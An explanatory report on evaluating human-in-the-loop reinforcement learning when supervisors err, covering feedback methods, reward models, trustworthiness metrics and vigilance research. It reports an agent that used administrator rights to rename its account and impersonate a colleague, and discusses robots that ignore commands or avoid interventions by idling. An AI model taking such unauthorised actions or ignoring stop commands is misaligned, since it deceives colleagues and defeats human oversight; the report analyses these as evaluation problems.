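# Evaluating the trustworthiness of human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning when the human supervisor is fallible

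## How people supervise reinforcement learning agents

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. In human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning, people rate what the agent does, compare stretches of its behaviour, tell it what to do next, or stop it and take control. They are usually involved because many tasks are easy to judge but hard to specify. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. Most people can recognise a good result, but it is unclear how to write a reward for either task in terms of a robot's sensor readings.

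This report calls a person in any of these roles a supervisor, though research papers also use teacher, trainer, rater or operator. Supervisors get distracted, tire, misjudge and share blind spots, so a system that learned well from an attentive expert may learn badly from a busy non-expert. How badly depends on how the learning algorithm uses ratings, corrections and the absence of feedback.

### States, actions, rewards and policies

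Suppose a robot arm beside a kitchen sink has to unload a tray, putting glasses on the upper shelf and mugs on the lower one. Its supervisor is washing dishes a metre away and looks up now and then.

The state is the robot's current situation, including where the cups and gripper are and whether the gripper is holding anything. In practice, the robot observes only camera images and joint readings. An action is one small command, such as moving the gripper two centimetres to the left or opening it. The reward is a number the robot receives after each action. The simplest choice is 1 when a cup is placed on the correct shelf and 0 otherwise. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. It usually gives each possible action a probability instead of naming a single one.

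Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, state the standard goal, which is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right]$$

The action value, written Q(s, a), is the total reward expected after taking action *a* in state *s* and then following the policy. The advantage is the action value minus the average for that state, so it measures how much better or worse an action is than what the policy would normally do. For example, turning a mug to get a firmer grip earns no immediate reward, but its action value can be high because a firm grip makes the mug more likely to end up on the shelf.

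### Four kinds of human input

The simplest input is a rating. The supervisor watches the agent and presses one button for good and another for bad. She does not need to be able to do the task herself. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that being able to assess the result of an action is enough. The agent receives a number for its latest action, and methods differ in how they interpret it. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2011 system by Pilarski and others that used the rating as the reward itself, +0.5 or −0.5, and entered 0 whenever the trainer did nothing. TAMER, which Knox and Stone published in 2009, was inspired by clicker training for animals, according to *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020). It treats a rating as an action value under the policy the trainer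 has in mind, learns to predict the ratings, and picks the action with the highest prediction. COACH, from 2017, treats a rating as an advantage, so praise means that the action was better than what the agent usually does.

These details matter when the supervisor stops giving feedback. Suppose she praises the robot the first few times it puts a glass on the upper shelf, then turns back to the dishes and says nothing. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), the paper on COACH, calls this pattern diminishing returns and recommends it because it saves the trainer effort once the agent has adopted a good action. Under the 2011 scheme, silence counts as zero, so a correct action that used to earn half a point now earns nothing.

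Trainers also differ in what they mean when they give no feedback. Zhang and colleagues cite Loftin and others (2016), who found that some trainers reward correct actions and ignore wrong ones, while others concentrate on punishment. Silence is therefore mild criticism from the first kind of trainer and mild approval from the second. Cederborg and others (2015) told trainers what their silence would mean, and the agent performed well only when it interpreted silence the same way. This work covers only intentional silence, not cases where the supervisor gave no feedback because she was busy with something else.

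Comparisons require less precision from the supervisor. Software shows her two short clips of the robot at work, and she picks the better one. The agent learns which clip she preferred, but not how good either one is or which movement made the difference. If she doesn't answer, the pair adds nothing to the data. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, raters gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and a learned model supplied feedback on the rest.

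Advice guides an agent's future actions. *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adopts a broad definition from a survey by Najar and Chetouani, in which advice covers any signal a teacher can send without executing the task, including ratings. *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (2020) uses the term "contextual instruction" for the narrower, more familiar kind of advice, which suggests a single action in the present situation. For example, a supervisor might say "upper shelf" to a robot holding a cup. She has to know a right answer, which a rater need not, and she has to have seen which cup the robot is holding. The algorithm may obey the suggestion or raise the probability of the suggested action, which is known as policy shaping. According to *A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2024), an early system, Maclin and Shavlik's RATLE,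 translated natural-language suggestions into adjustments to action values. *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019) reports that combining instructions with ratings sped up learning by 80% in a simulated object-sorting task. When no advice comes, the agent follows its own policy. Silence is weak evidence of whether the next action is right, since the adviser may be content or may not have looked.

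An intervention is the most forceful input. The supervisor watches the robot live, sees a glass slipping, and blocks the movement or takes over the arm. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) proposes a scheme for blocking dangerous actions in which the agent receives a large negative reward but isn't told that a person was involved. A full takeover can give the agent much more information. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) divides each recording into parts. It treats the actions well before the takeover as good enough, those just before it as bad, and the expert's own movements as examples to copy. With a human expert supervising a driving task, in simulation and on a real vehicle, the method learned to avoid collisions from about one minute of expert control.

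The method needs little input from the expert because it counts every moment without a takeover as approval. This assumes that the expert steps in as soon as the robot's behaviour becomes unacceptable, which is reasonable when she is watching a rally car but not when she is busy washing dishes. If the robot lays a glass on its side while her back is turned, the method counts that action as good enough.

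Newer robot systems infer less from the supervisor not intervening. In *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026), an operator supervised a Franka robot arm with a 3D mouse. At each override, the system stores the operator's action as preferred and the action the policy had proposed at that instant as rejected. Training then pulls the policy towards the first and away from the second, with a strength that depends on the state. In states where the operator did not intervene, training pushes that strength towards zero, so not intervening counts as neither guidance nor approval. Working afterwards without help, the robot succeeded in 100% of trials at pressing a bell, 70% at pushing a ball and 68% at moving a sandbag.

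*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced HIL-SERL, an older system that also lets an operator take over during training, often at first and less as the policy improves. The paper reports 100% success on every task tried, mostly assembly jobs, after 1 to 2.5 hours of training in nearly all cases. Imitation learning averaged 49.7%. When Mo and colleagues ran HIL-SERL on their own three tasks, it succeeded 98%, 36% and 16% of the time. The tasks and laboratory were different, and the way operators intervene also matters. Luo and colleagues warn operators against repeatedly steering the robot all the way to success, because the agent then overestimates how well things are going and training can become unstable.

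### Learning a reward from comparisons

Comparisons need more processing than the other inputs, because a judgment like "this clip is better" must first be converted into a reward. Christiano and colleagues use two neural networks, a policy and a reward model. The reward model takes a state and an action and predicts how good a human judge would consider them.

The software cuts the policy's behaviour into clips of one to two seconds and shows a person two of them side by side. The person can choose either clip, call them equal, or say that they cannot be compared, in which case the software drops the pair. The reward model trains on these answers, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to collect as much predicted reward as it can, which produces new clips. All of these steps run at the same time, so the comparisons reflect the agent's current behaviour.

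The link between a choice and a reward is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Let R_A be the sum of the predicted rewards over all the steps in clip A, and R_B the same sum for clip B. The probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}}$$

The prediction depends only on the difference between the two clips' total predicted rewards. If clip A shows the robot placing a glass neatly on the upper shelf and clip B shows it fumbling the glass, but the totals are equal, the model predicts a 50% chance that the supervisor picks A. That chance rises to 73% if A's total is higher by 1, and to 95% if it is higher by 3. Training adjusts the predicted rewards to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Chess rating systems similarly use the gap between two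 players' ratings to predict the chance that one beats the other.

The formula gives almost no chance of a mistake on an obvious pair, so a single careless click could change the reward model a lot. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. The predicted probability becomes 0.9 × P + 0.05, where P is the formula's original prediction, so the chance of a wrong answer is at least 5% on any pair. This adjustment suits slips that are equally likely on any pair, but it doesn't correct for a rater who misjudges the same kind of clip every time.

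In the main experiments, human contractors answered the questions after reading a one- or two-sentence description of the task. They took three to five seconds on an average question and spent between 30 minutes and 5 hours in total on each task. The researchers also used a simulated supervisor, a program that always prefers the clip with the higher true reward. Agents with human raters learned most of the simulated robot tasks and Atari games. On some of them, they did better than agents trained on the true reward, possibly because people gave credit for partial progress that the true reward ignored.

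*PrefO2O* (2026) still describes preference-based learning in terms of paired clips and the Bradley-Terry formula. In language models, the state is the prompt plus the text written so far, the action is the next word or piece of a word, and people compare whole responses instead of clips. A reward model learns from their choices to give each response a single number. The language model is then trained to raise that number, while a penalty keeps it close to its starting point. In a passage reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that analyses companies' published terms, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) lists "preference selection" among the jobs that workers on data platforms do to improve the company's models. Comparing two long answers to a technical question is harder than comparing two-second clips, but the formula treats both choices the same way.

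### Training, guarding and the outcome

A supervisor who takes control of a robot to save a falling glass protects the glass and also produces training data. *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Retzlaff, Das and colleagues, 2024) separates these jobs by phase: people give feedback while the agent learns, test it before release, and after release decide whether it keeps learning or runs with a fixed policy. If the policy is fixed, a takeover can still protect the glass, but the robot learns nothing from it.

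In working systems, people often use the same control to guard a robot and to train it. *UniIntervene++* (2026) routes both corrective actions and safety overrides through one 3D mouse, and keeps the human override available as an external safety layer. *ROVE* (2026) describes earlier work by Liu and others in which human help during deployment both rescued the robot from failures and improved its policy over time. Errors in guarding and training still need to be counted separately because they have different consequences. A missed safety override can result in a broken glass right away, while a missed training correction may cause no damage that day but leave the robot to repeat the same bad grip a month later, around someone else.

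A robot can avoid interventions without doing its task. For example, a cup-sorting robot that held its arm still would give its supervisor no dangerous movement to interrupt, but it would leave every cup on the tray. More generally, *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) points out that methods which train an agent only to avoid interventions rely on the assumption that the interventions determine the wanted behaviour. One such method, RLIF, performed well when interventions were highly informative and got worse as they became less so.

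Supervisors' corrections can be wrong. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with remotely controlling robots supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks and tended to step in when it stalled. Their action was better than the robot's in only 51.8–69.9% of corrections, according to a reference estimate of action values.

This is why HIL-SERL and OHP-RL both take their task reward from a separate classifier, which labels camera images by whether the robot has finished the task, rather than from the operator's corrections. In Mo and colleagues' tests, HACO, which learns from interventions without using the task reward, had success rates of 0%, 6% and 4% on the three tasks. However, the classifier also depends on people. Luo and colleagues typically trained theirs on about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure that operators had produced by driving the robot. Its accuracy was generally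 above 95%, and the remaining errors go directly into the reward.

Checking whether the robot does what the household wanted requires a reference outcome, a measure of success that does not depend on the supervisor whose feedback trained the agent. Christiano and colleagues withheld the true task reward from the agent during training, then used it as the reference outcome to grade the agent. In the kitchen, the reference outcome could simply be a count of the glasses on the upper shelf by someone who took no part in the training.

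## What it means for a supervised system to be trustworthy

The number of glasses the robot puts on the upper shelf measures how well it did with one supervisor on one afternoon. If that supervisor was the engineer who built the robot, the count is poor evidence of how the robot will do when supervised by a teenager distracted by a phone.

A supervised system is trustworthy when evidence shows, with a stated level of confidence, that it meets a stated standard with stated supervisors under stated conditions. For the kitchen robot, the standard might be that it puts at least 90% of cups on the right shelf and halts within a second of a stop command. The evidence might show with 95% confidence that the robot meets this standard when the supervisors are adults from ordinary households who have had ten minutes of instruction and are washing dishes while they supervise. That evidence would not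 show that the robot is trustworthy with supervisors who have had no instruction, or that a robot that handles knives is trustworthy.

In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) accept a reliability claim only if it comes with a definition of failure, an operating envelope and documented evidence. The envelope is the range of conditions in which the claim holds, including the intended users. Supervisors should be listed separately from other users because their judgements shape what the system does. Pan and colleagues add that evidence stays valid only while the conditions remain materially unchanged. This is a problem for a robot that learns from every correction, because it will keep changing slightly after it has been tested.

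The confidence part is easy to get wrong when people are involved. Eight supervisors who each oversee 1,000 tasks produce 8,000 results, but the sample is still only eight supervisors. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a framework for deciding when a company can put an AI agent to work, states that the unit of sampling must match the unit the claim is about. For a claim about supervisors in general, that unit is the supervisor. A random sample of eight, the number who took part in the *Q-OIL* study, has a 43% chance of including nobody from the worst tenth of the population. To show with 95% confidence that at least nine in ten supervisors would reach a standard, an evaluator needs 29 randomly chosen supervisors, all of whom must reach it.

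### Trust, average performance, robustness and safety

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people rely on machines, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and they are vulnerable. This attitude can be mistaken. The review distinguishes trust from reliance, which is behaviour. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but not have time to switch it on.

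One diagram plots trust against the automation's capability, which is also labeled trustworthiness. Overtrust is trust that exceeds capability, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automated controllers that might have helped them.

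In a supervised system, the supervisor's trust in the robot affects how well the system performs. If the robot does well partly because its supervisor catches its mistakes, a supervisor who trusts it too much will watch it less closely, and the system will perform worse.

People also tend to overrate the effect of their own feedback, so a supervisor's satisfaction with an agent she has trained is weak evidence that the training worked. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) describes an experiment in which people corrected an agent that collected coloured balls in a simple grid world. After each round, the software picked whichever of a few ready-made policies agreed best with the corrections so far. The researchers graded the policies independently, by average score over 18 boards, and the new policy was sometimes worse than the old one. Participants tended to assume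 that their feedback had helped, even though the researchers had told them that an update could do harm. They judged better after watching the old and new policies side by side on a board where the two scores differed most.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses an older engineering term, dependability, for "service that can justifiably be trusted under stated conditions". The word "justifiably" separates dependability from trust, because a justification requires evidence about the system and not just about how people feel about it.

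Average performance can be part of that evidence, but it leaves out a lot, including whether failures are consistent. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that an agent that always fails on the same tasks can have the same average as one that fails at random. Their measure of consistency runs each task several times to find its success rate p, then averages (2p − 1)² over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1, while an agent with an 80% chance of success on every task scores 0.36. The difference matters to a supervisor because, if the robot drops only wet glasses, she can look up when a wet one comes along.

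Robustness is how much of its performance a system keeps when conditions get worse. Rabanser and colleagues measure it by dividing an agent's success rate under faults by its normal success rate and capping the result at 1. A poor agent can therefore get a perfect score, for example by succeeding 20% of the time both with and without faults.

Safety depends on how bad the failures are. In the same paper, the safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity. An agent that causes the most severe kind of harm in 1% of runs still scores 0.99, so Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall average and treat it as a hard constraint. A safe robot is also not necessarily useful.

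In reinforcement learning, "trustworthy" often refers to a list of properties. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) surveys work on robustness to perturbations, safety, and generalisation to new situations. It takes the human's preferences as given and leaves human feedback to a closing discussion of future work. That is a sensible scope for a survey, but it excludes supervisors who make mistakes. An agent can cope with a noisy camera, respect its safety limits and work in kitchens it has never seen, and still have learned to put things on the wrong shelf because its supervisor wasn't looking.

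### The policy alone and the pair at work

Supervised training produces a policy that may later run without supervision. When a person supervises the agent during use, the system to evaluate is the person and the agent working together. The policy and this combined system need separate evaluations because either can be good while the other is bad.

Suppose the kitchen robot puts 80% of cups in the right place alone, and an attentive supervisor corrects three-quarters of its failures. Together they get 95% right. If a household relies on that 95% and leaves the robot unsupervised overnight, one cup in five will end up in the wrong place. A supervisor can also make the pair do worse than the robot alone, by taking over when the robot was doing fine. Chatrath and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 studies, by Vaccaro and others, in which combinations of humans and AI did worse on average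 than the better of the two alone.

The supervisor's errors also take effect at different times. A policy tested alone reflects only the supervisor errors that entered its training. When a fixed policy is tested together with its supervisor, the result also reflects whatever the supervisor misses during the test. If the agent keeps learning after release, or if developers retrain it when its environment changes (an option Retzlaff and colleagues also list), the pair's result depends partly on what supervisors did months earlier. An evaluation therefore needs to record its date and the version of the policy tested.

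### Measuring performance across supervisors

Suppose two systems each consist of a person and an agent working together. System A succeeds in 95% of tasks when the supervisor is attentive and 60% when the supervisor is distracted. System B succeeds in 88% and 84%, respectively. A would outperform B by seven percentage points in a demonstration with an attentive expert.

If d is the share of tasks during which the supervisor is distracted, the average success rates in per cent are

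$$A(d) = 95 - 35d, \qquad B(d) = 88 - 4d$$

| Share of tasks with a distracted supervisor | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0% | 88.0% |
| 10% | 91.5% | 87.6% |
| 20% | 88.0% | 87.2% |
| 30% | 84.5% | 86.8% |
| 50% | 77.5% | 86.0% |
| 100% | 60.0% | 84.0% |

The two agents have equal average success when 7 = 31d, which is a distraction rate of about 23%. Agent A does better below that rate and agent B does better above it. Choosing between them on average success therefore requires knowing how often supervisors will be distracted in use, which is a property of the workplace rather than of either agent.

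Each column of the table gives a degradation curve, which plots performance against the rate or severity of supervisor error. This is the most informative of the common measures, but each curve applies only to the kind of error used to produce it. A curve based on random mistakes does not show how the system would perform with supervisors who all misjudge the same kind of cup. The straight lines here also depend on the assumption that distraction during one task affects only that task. If the agent is learning, one careless session can affect every later task, and the curve may bend or drop suddenly, which two measured points would not reveal.

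The mean over supervisors is a single point on such a curve, and it depends on the mix of people. It can also hide that a system works badly for some of them. For example, if a robot succeeds 90% of the time for 17 supervisors and 50% of the time for three others, the mean is 84%.

A low quantile helps show how the system performs for the people it serves badly. The 10% quantile is the highest success rate that at least nine supervisors in ten reach, which in this group is 50%. It doesn't reflect how far below that rate the remaining supervisors fall. If one of the three never got a cup onto the right shelf, the quantile would still be 50%.

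To be sure of covering everyone, an evaluator can take the worst case over a stated set. This is the approach of robust reinforcement learning, which Xu and colleagues write as

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{U \in \mathcal{F}}\ J(\pi, U)$$

Here π is the policy, J is its expected total reward, and U is an uncertain quantity, such as sensor readings or the reward, that can take any value in the set F. The aim is to find the policy with the highest J under the least favourable U. Evaluating a finished system means keeping the policy fixed and letting U range over supervisors.

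With attentive and distracted supervisors in the set, the worst case is 60% for A and 84% for B. These figures depend on which supervisors are included. If the set also contains a saboteur who always names the wrong shelf, an obedient robot's worst case falls to zero, however well it does with everyone else. The worst case also does not reflect how likely the robot is to have the supervisor who produces it.

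Xu and colleagues describe a less severe version that takes the worst case over plausible distributions instead of single values. If distraction could be anywhere from 10% to 40%, A's lowest average is 81% and B's is 86.4%. If the employer can guarantee a range of 10% to 20%, A's lowest average is 88% and B's is 87.2%, so A becomes the better choice.

The break-even error rate is the supervisor's error rate above which the agent would do better alone. Calculating it requires also measuring how often the agent succeeds without her. If A's agent alone succeeds 74% of the time and B's 86%, A breaks even at a distraction rate of 60% and B at 50%. A seems more robust by this measure, but B has the higher success rate at any distraction rate above 23%. The break-even rate also doesn't measure how much worse a system does once the supervisor exceeds it. With a permanently distracted supervisor,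 A's success rate is 14 percentage points lower than its agent's would be alone, while B's is only two points lower.

### How much human review a target requires

All these measures assess how well the system does with the supervision held fixed. An employer may instead want to know how much human work it takes to reach a given success rate. Chatrath and colleagues compared 16 AI systems this way on 750 clinical audit questions, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The systems were language-model agents that produced finished work and did not learn from their reviewers, but the same arithmetic applies to a robot that calls for help.

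Each agent gave a verdict and a percentage for how confident it was. Verdicts above a threshold stood, and the rest counted as going to a clinician. If c is the share of cases that the agent keeps, a its success rate on those, and h the reviewer's success rate on the others, the reliability of the whole system is

$$R = c\,a + (1 - c)\,h$$

The researchers chose each threshold on half of the cases, with a margin of five points, then tested it unchanged on the other half. A system qualified only if its lower 95% confidence bound reached the 76% target.

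On their own, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To qualify, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to review, while Sonnet 5 had to send only 29.6%. Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to which of its verdicts were wrong. Based on calculations from the published figures, Sonnet 5 was right on about 84% of the cases it did not send to review, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4.

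No clinician reviewed any of these cases, however. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would succeed 90% of the time, and they acknowledge that their results depend on this assumption. It also meant that no system could exceed 90%, because no agent did better than that on the cases it kept.

They also calculated the minimum accuracy reviewers need on referred cases for each system to meet the target, which is 80.5% with GPT-5.4 and 67.7% with Sonnet 5. If reviewers got 75% of these cases right, only the Sonnet 5 system would meet the target. These minimums differ from the break-even error rate, because a reviewer can improve on the agent's own answers and still leave the system short of the target.

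The 90% figure may be too high. Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that the referred cases may be harder than average, because they are the ones the agent was unsure about. A reviewer who handles 39% of the caseload may also tire sooner than one who handles 30%. Until someone measures how real reviewers perform on the referred cases, the review percentages are best read as a ranking of how well the agents flag their own mistakes.

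They are rough even as a ranking. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate alone, and Qwen's confidence predicted its mistakes better than MiniMax's did. But Qwen needed 61.9% review, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax, because Qwen's confidence scores came in coarse steps and the nearest available threshold overshot the target by 11 points.

GLM-5.2 shows why the claim's confidence requirement matters. Its estimated reliability was 76.2%, just over the target, but the lower confidence bound was 72.5%, below the target, so it did not qualify. Better reviewers could not have changed this because they would have seen only 10.9% of its cases, the smallest share for any model.

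### An agent that ignores its supervisor

Suppose a robot ignores commands and puts 96% of cups on the right shelf, regardless of who is at the sink. Its degradation curve is flat, its worst case equals its mean, and no supervisor error can lower its accuracy. It beats both A and B at every distraction rate.

If a system's performance stays flat as supervision gets worse, it may be coping with bad supervision or it may have no working supervision at all. Comparing its performance with an attentive supervisor and with none shows which. If the robot scores 96% either way, the supervisor is contributing nothing. The robot is still trustworthy for a household that only wants its cups on the right shelves, but not for one that also needs it to halt on command, however high its score.

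Wang and colleagues make the same distinction between completing a task and completing it using only authorised actions. They describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent used its administrator rights in the company chat to rename its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and waited 81 turns for a reply. It failed, but if that person had sent the right address, it could have finished the job. It would then have received a perfect score for task completion despite the unauthorised change to the account.

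A trustworthy agent need not obey every signal. It may do better to discount advice from a supervisor who is usually wrong, but when it should do so depends on how well it can estimate her reliability. Evaluators need to decide in advance which signals the agent may discount. For example, they could let it discount advice about shelves but not a command to stop.

### An agent that carries out a mistaken instruction

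Now the supervisor glances up, mistakes a mug for a glass and says "upper shelf". The robot puts the mug on the upper shelf, as she asked.

Wang and colleagues distinguish failures caused by a brief that was defective from the start, in a way the agent could not have known, from failures in which the agent had adequate information and made the wrong decision. If a robot puts a mug on the wrong shelf, the fault lies in the instruction if nobody ever taught it where mugs go, but the robot had reason to hesitate if it had learned that mugs belong below. The distinction helps whoever has to fix the problem, but the system has missed its standard in both cases. Because trustworthiness belongs to the person and robot together, recording a failure here does not mean blaming the robot.

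The household may have changed its mind about mugs, in which case the instruction was correct and the standard is out of date. To tell a change of mind from a mistaken instruction, an evaluator has to get the standard from the household beforehand, not from the command under test. An evaluator who scores the robot on obedience will count every mistaken instruction it follows as a success.

The robot could also have stopped and asked. Pan and colleagues count it as reliable behaviour when a system detects that its reasoning is unsupported and refers the matter to a person, and Wang and colleagues allow for "safe termination" with a question or a handover. If questions count as success, the standard also needs a limit on how many the robot may ask. In the clinical audits, Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro met the 76% target only by sending every case to a reviewer.

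## How distracted, tired and inexperienced supervisors err

A supervisor may call a mug a glass because she is distracted and glanced up for only half a second, because she is tired after two hours of her shift, or because she is an inexperienced babysitter who was never told which cups go where. The robot receives the same wrong command in each case, but each cause makes different mistakes likely over the rest of the day.

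Distraction mostly causes omissions and delays. A supervisor who is on the phone gives no feedback, or objects to a bad grip only after the glass has fallen. Tiredness causes drift, so at the end of a session she allows a movement she would have stopped at the start. Inexperience causes systematic error in particular situations. A babysitter who mistakes the household's glass mugs for glasses will send them to the upper shelf every time, however alert she is, but may judge every other cup correctly.

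These are tendencies, and the evidence shows that they overlap. Tired people also miss things and respond late, and a supervisor's feedback can drift because they are learning.

### How attention declines during a watch

The best measurements of tiring observers come from people who were not supervising learning agents. During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators missed more submarines the longer they had been on watch, and the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes the test Mackworth designed. A pointer moved one step round a plain white dial every second, and participants had to report when it skipped a step, which happened 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every 100 movements.

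*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review that applies vigilance research to tank crews, reports that detection fell by about 10% after 30 minutes, then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. In later experiments, the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. A ten-minute trial with a fresh supervisor therefore measures her performance near its best.

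Tiredness and distraction are hard to separate in Mackworth's other conditions. A half-hour break restored performance completely. Participants who had to listen for a telephone message while watching the clock did worse overall, but improved sharply when the message encouraged them to try harder. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) describes a later experiment in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decline in performance. An interrupted supervisor may miss the cases that occur while she is away but judge the next ones better.

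Tiredness also delays responses. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* reports that detections fell during a session, while responses on another part of the test became slower, more variable and more often very late. A supervisor who objects late may therefore be tired rather than distracted.

It is unclear how far these results apply to people who rate language models. A rater comparing two long answers has to give a verdict on every pair, whereas Mackworth's participants spent nearly all their time with nothing to report. *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task* studied a task closer to rating, because it required thought as well as watching. Lapses and a growing tendency to guess "no" appeared there too, but their effects on people's responses were modest and partly cancelled each other out. Employers who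 want to know how long raters can work before their judgements get worse will have to measure this on the rating job itself.

### Sensitivity and response threshold

A supervisor who lets a bad grip pass may have been unable to tell it from a good one, or may have had doubts and kept quiet. Signal detection theory, which researchers began applying to watchkeeping in the early 1960s, separates these two explanations.

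The theory assumes that each movement gives her an impression of how wrong it looks. Faulty movements look worse on average, but some sound ones look bad and some faulty ones look fine. She objects when the impression exceeds a threshold. Her sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average impressions from faulty and sound movements, in standard deviations. Her response threshold, c, is the distance from the midpoint between those averages to the point at which she starts to object.

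An evaluator can estimate both from two proportions. Let H be the share of faulty movements she objects to, called the hit rate, and F the share of sound movements she objects to, called the false-alarm rate. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The formulas assume both sets of impressions follow bell curves of equal width. A supervisor who guesses has a d′ of 0. A positive c means a supervisor is reluctant to object, and a negative c means she objects readily.

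A hypothetical supervisor, when fresh, catches 80% of faults and objects to 10% of sound movements. Her sensitivity is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12, and her threshold is 0.22. After two hours she catches 60% of faults and objects to 5% of sound movements, so her sensitivity falls to 1.90 and her threshold rises to 0.70. The table compares these results with what would have happened if only one thing had changed.

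| Supervisor | Faults caught | False alarms | Sensitivity (d′) | Threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Tired | 60% | 5% | 1.90 | 0.70 |
| Only the threshold changes | 64% | 4% | 2.12 | 0.70 |
| Only the sensitivity changes | 77% | 12% | 1.90 | 0.22 |
| Fresh, but looks away a quarter of the time | 60% | 7.5% | 1.69 | 0.59 |

Most of the change comes from her greater reluctance to object, since the stricter threshold alone would lower her catch rate from 80% to 64%, while the loss of sensitivity alone would lower it only to 77%.

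If one movement in ten is faulty, the share of her objections that are correct rises from 47% when she is fresh to 57% when she is tired. But the share of faults among the movements she lets pass also rises, from 2.4% to 4.5%. A method that counts silence as approval will therefore approve more faulty movements when she is tired.

The remedy also depends on whether the supervisor fails to notice faults or hesitates to report them. If she notices them but hesitates, a third button for "not sure" could let the evaluator recover some of her doubts. The button won't help if she can no longer tell a bad grip from a good one. Broadbent and Gregory used a similar device in a 1965 experiment, where participants answered yes or no and said whether they were sure.

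The last row of the table shows a weakness of the method. When this supervisor is looking, she is as perceptive as ever, and her threshold hasn't changed. But because she misses a quarter of everything, the formulas make her appear both less sensitive and more reluctant. Klein and Feltmate warn that periods of inattention are hard to distinguish from a stricter threshold combined with lost sensitivity.

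### What changes as people tire

Researchers have argued since 1963 about which of these changes explains the decline. That year Broadbent and Gregory concluded that observers' thresholds became stricter while their sensitivity stayed the same, but J. Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity fell. In the 1970s Parasuraman proposed that both could be right, because sensitivity declined only when events came quickly and people had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. These conditions roughly describe the task of someone watching a live robot and remembering what a good grip looks like, but not that of a rater who sees two clips side by side.

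A 1995 meta-analysis by See and others, which Klein and Feltmate describe, found the loss of sensitivity to be more widespread. It covered 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992. The effect size was the fall in sensitivity from the first period to the last, divided by a measure of the statistical noise in each study. It averaged 0.71 overall, 0.72 for fast tasks that required people to remember a sensory standard, and 0.47 for fast tasks in which they compared symbols or numbers directly.

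Some of this apparent loss may be an artefact. *Beyond detection rate* explains that when false alarms are already close to zero, they have little room to fall, so a stricter threshold looks the same as lost sensitivity. Suppose an observer catches 80% of faults with 1% false alarms and later catches only 60%. If only her threshold has changed, her false-alarm rate should fall to about 0.2%. In a test with 200 sound movements, we would expect two false alarms before the change and fewer than one after it, a difference too small to detect.

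Thomson and others tested this by asking people to pick out words for four-legged animals. For one group, the other words included some animals without four legs, which were easier to mistake for targets and produced more false alarms. Sensitivity seemed to fall when the researchers analysed all the words together. When they compared the targets with only these similar words, the loss disappeared but the stricter threshold remained. Klein and Feltmate accept that such artefacts occur but don't think they justify ruling out sensitivity loss in every task.

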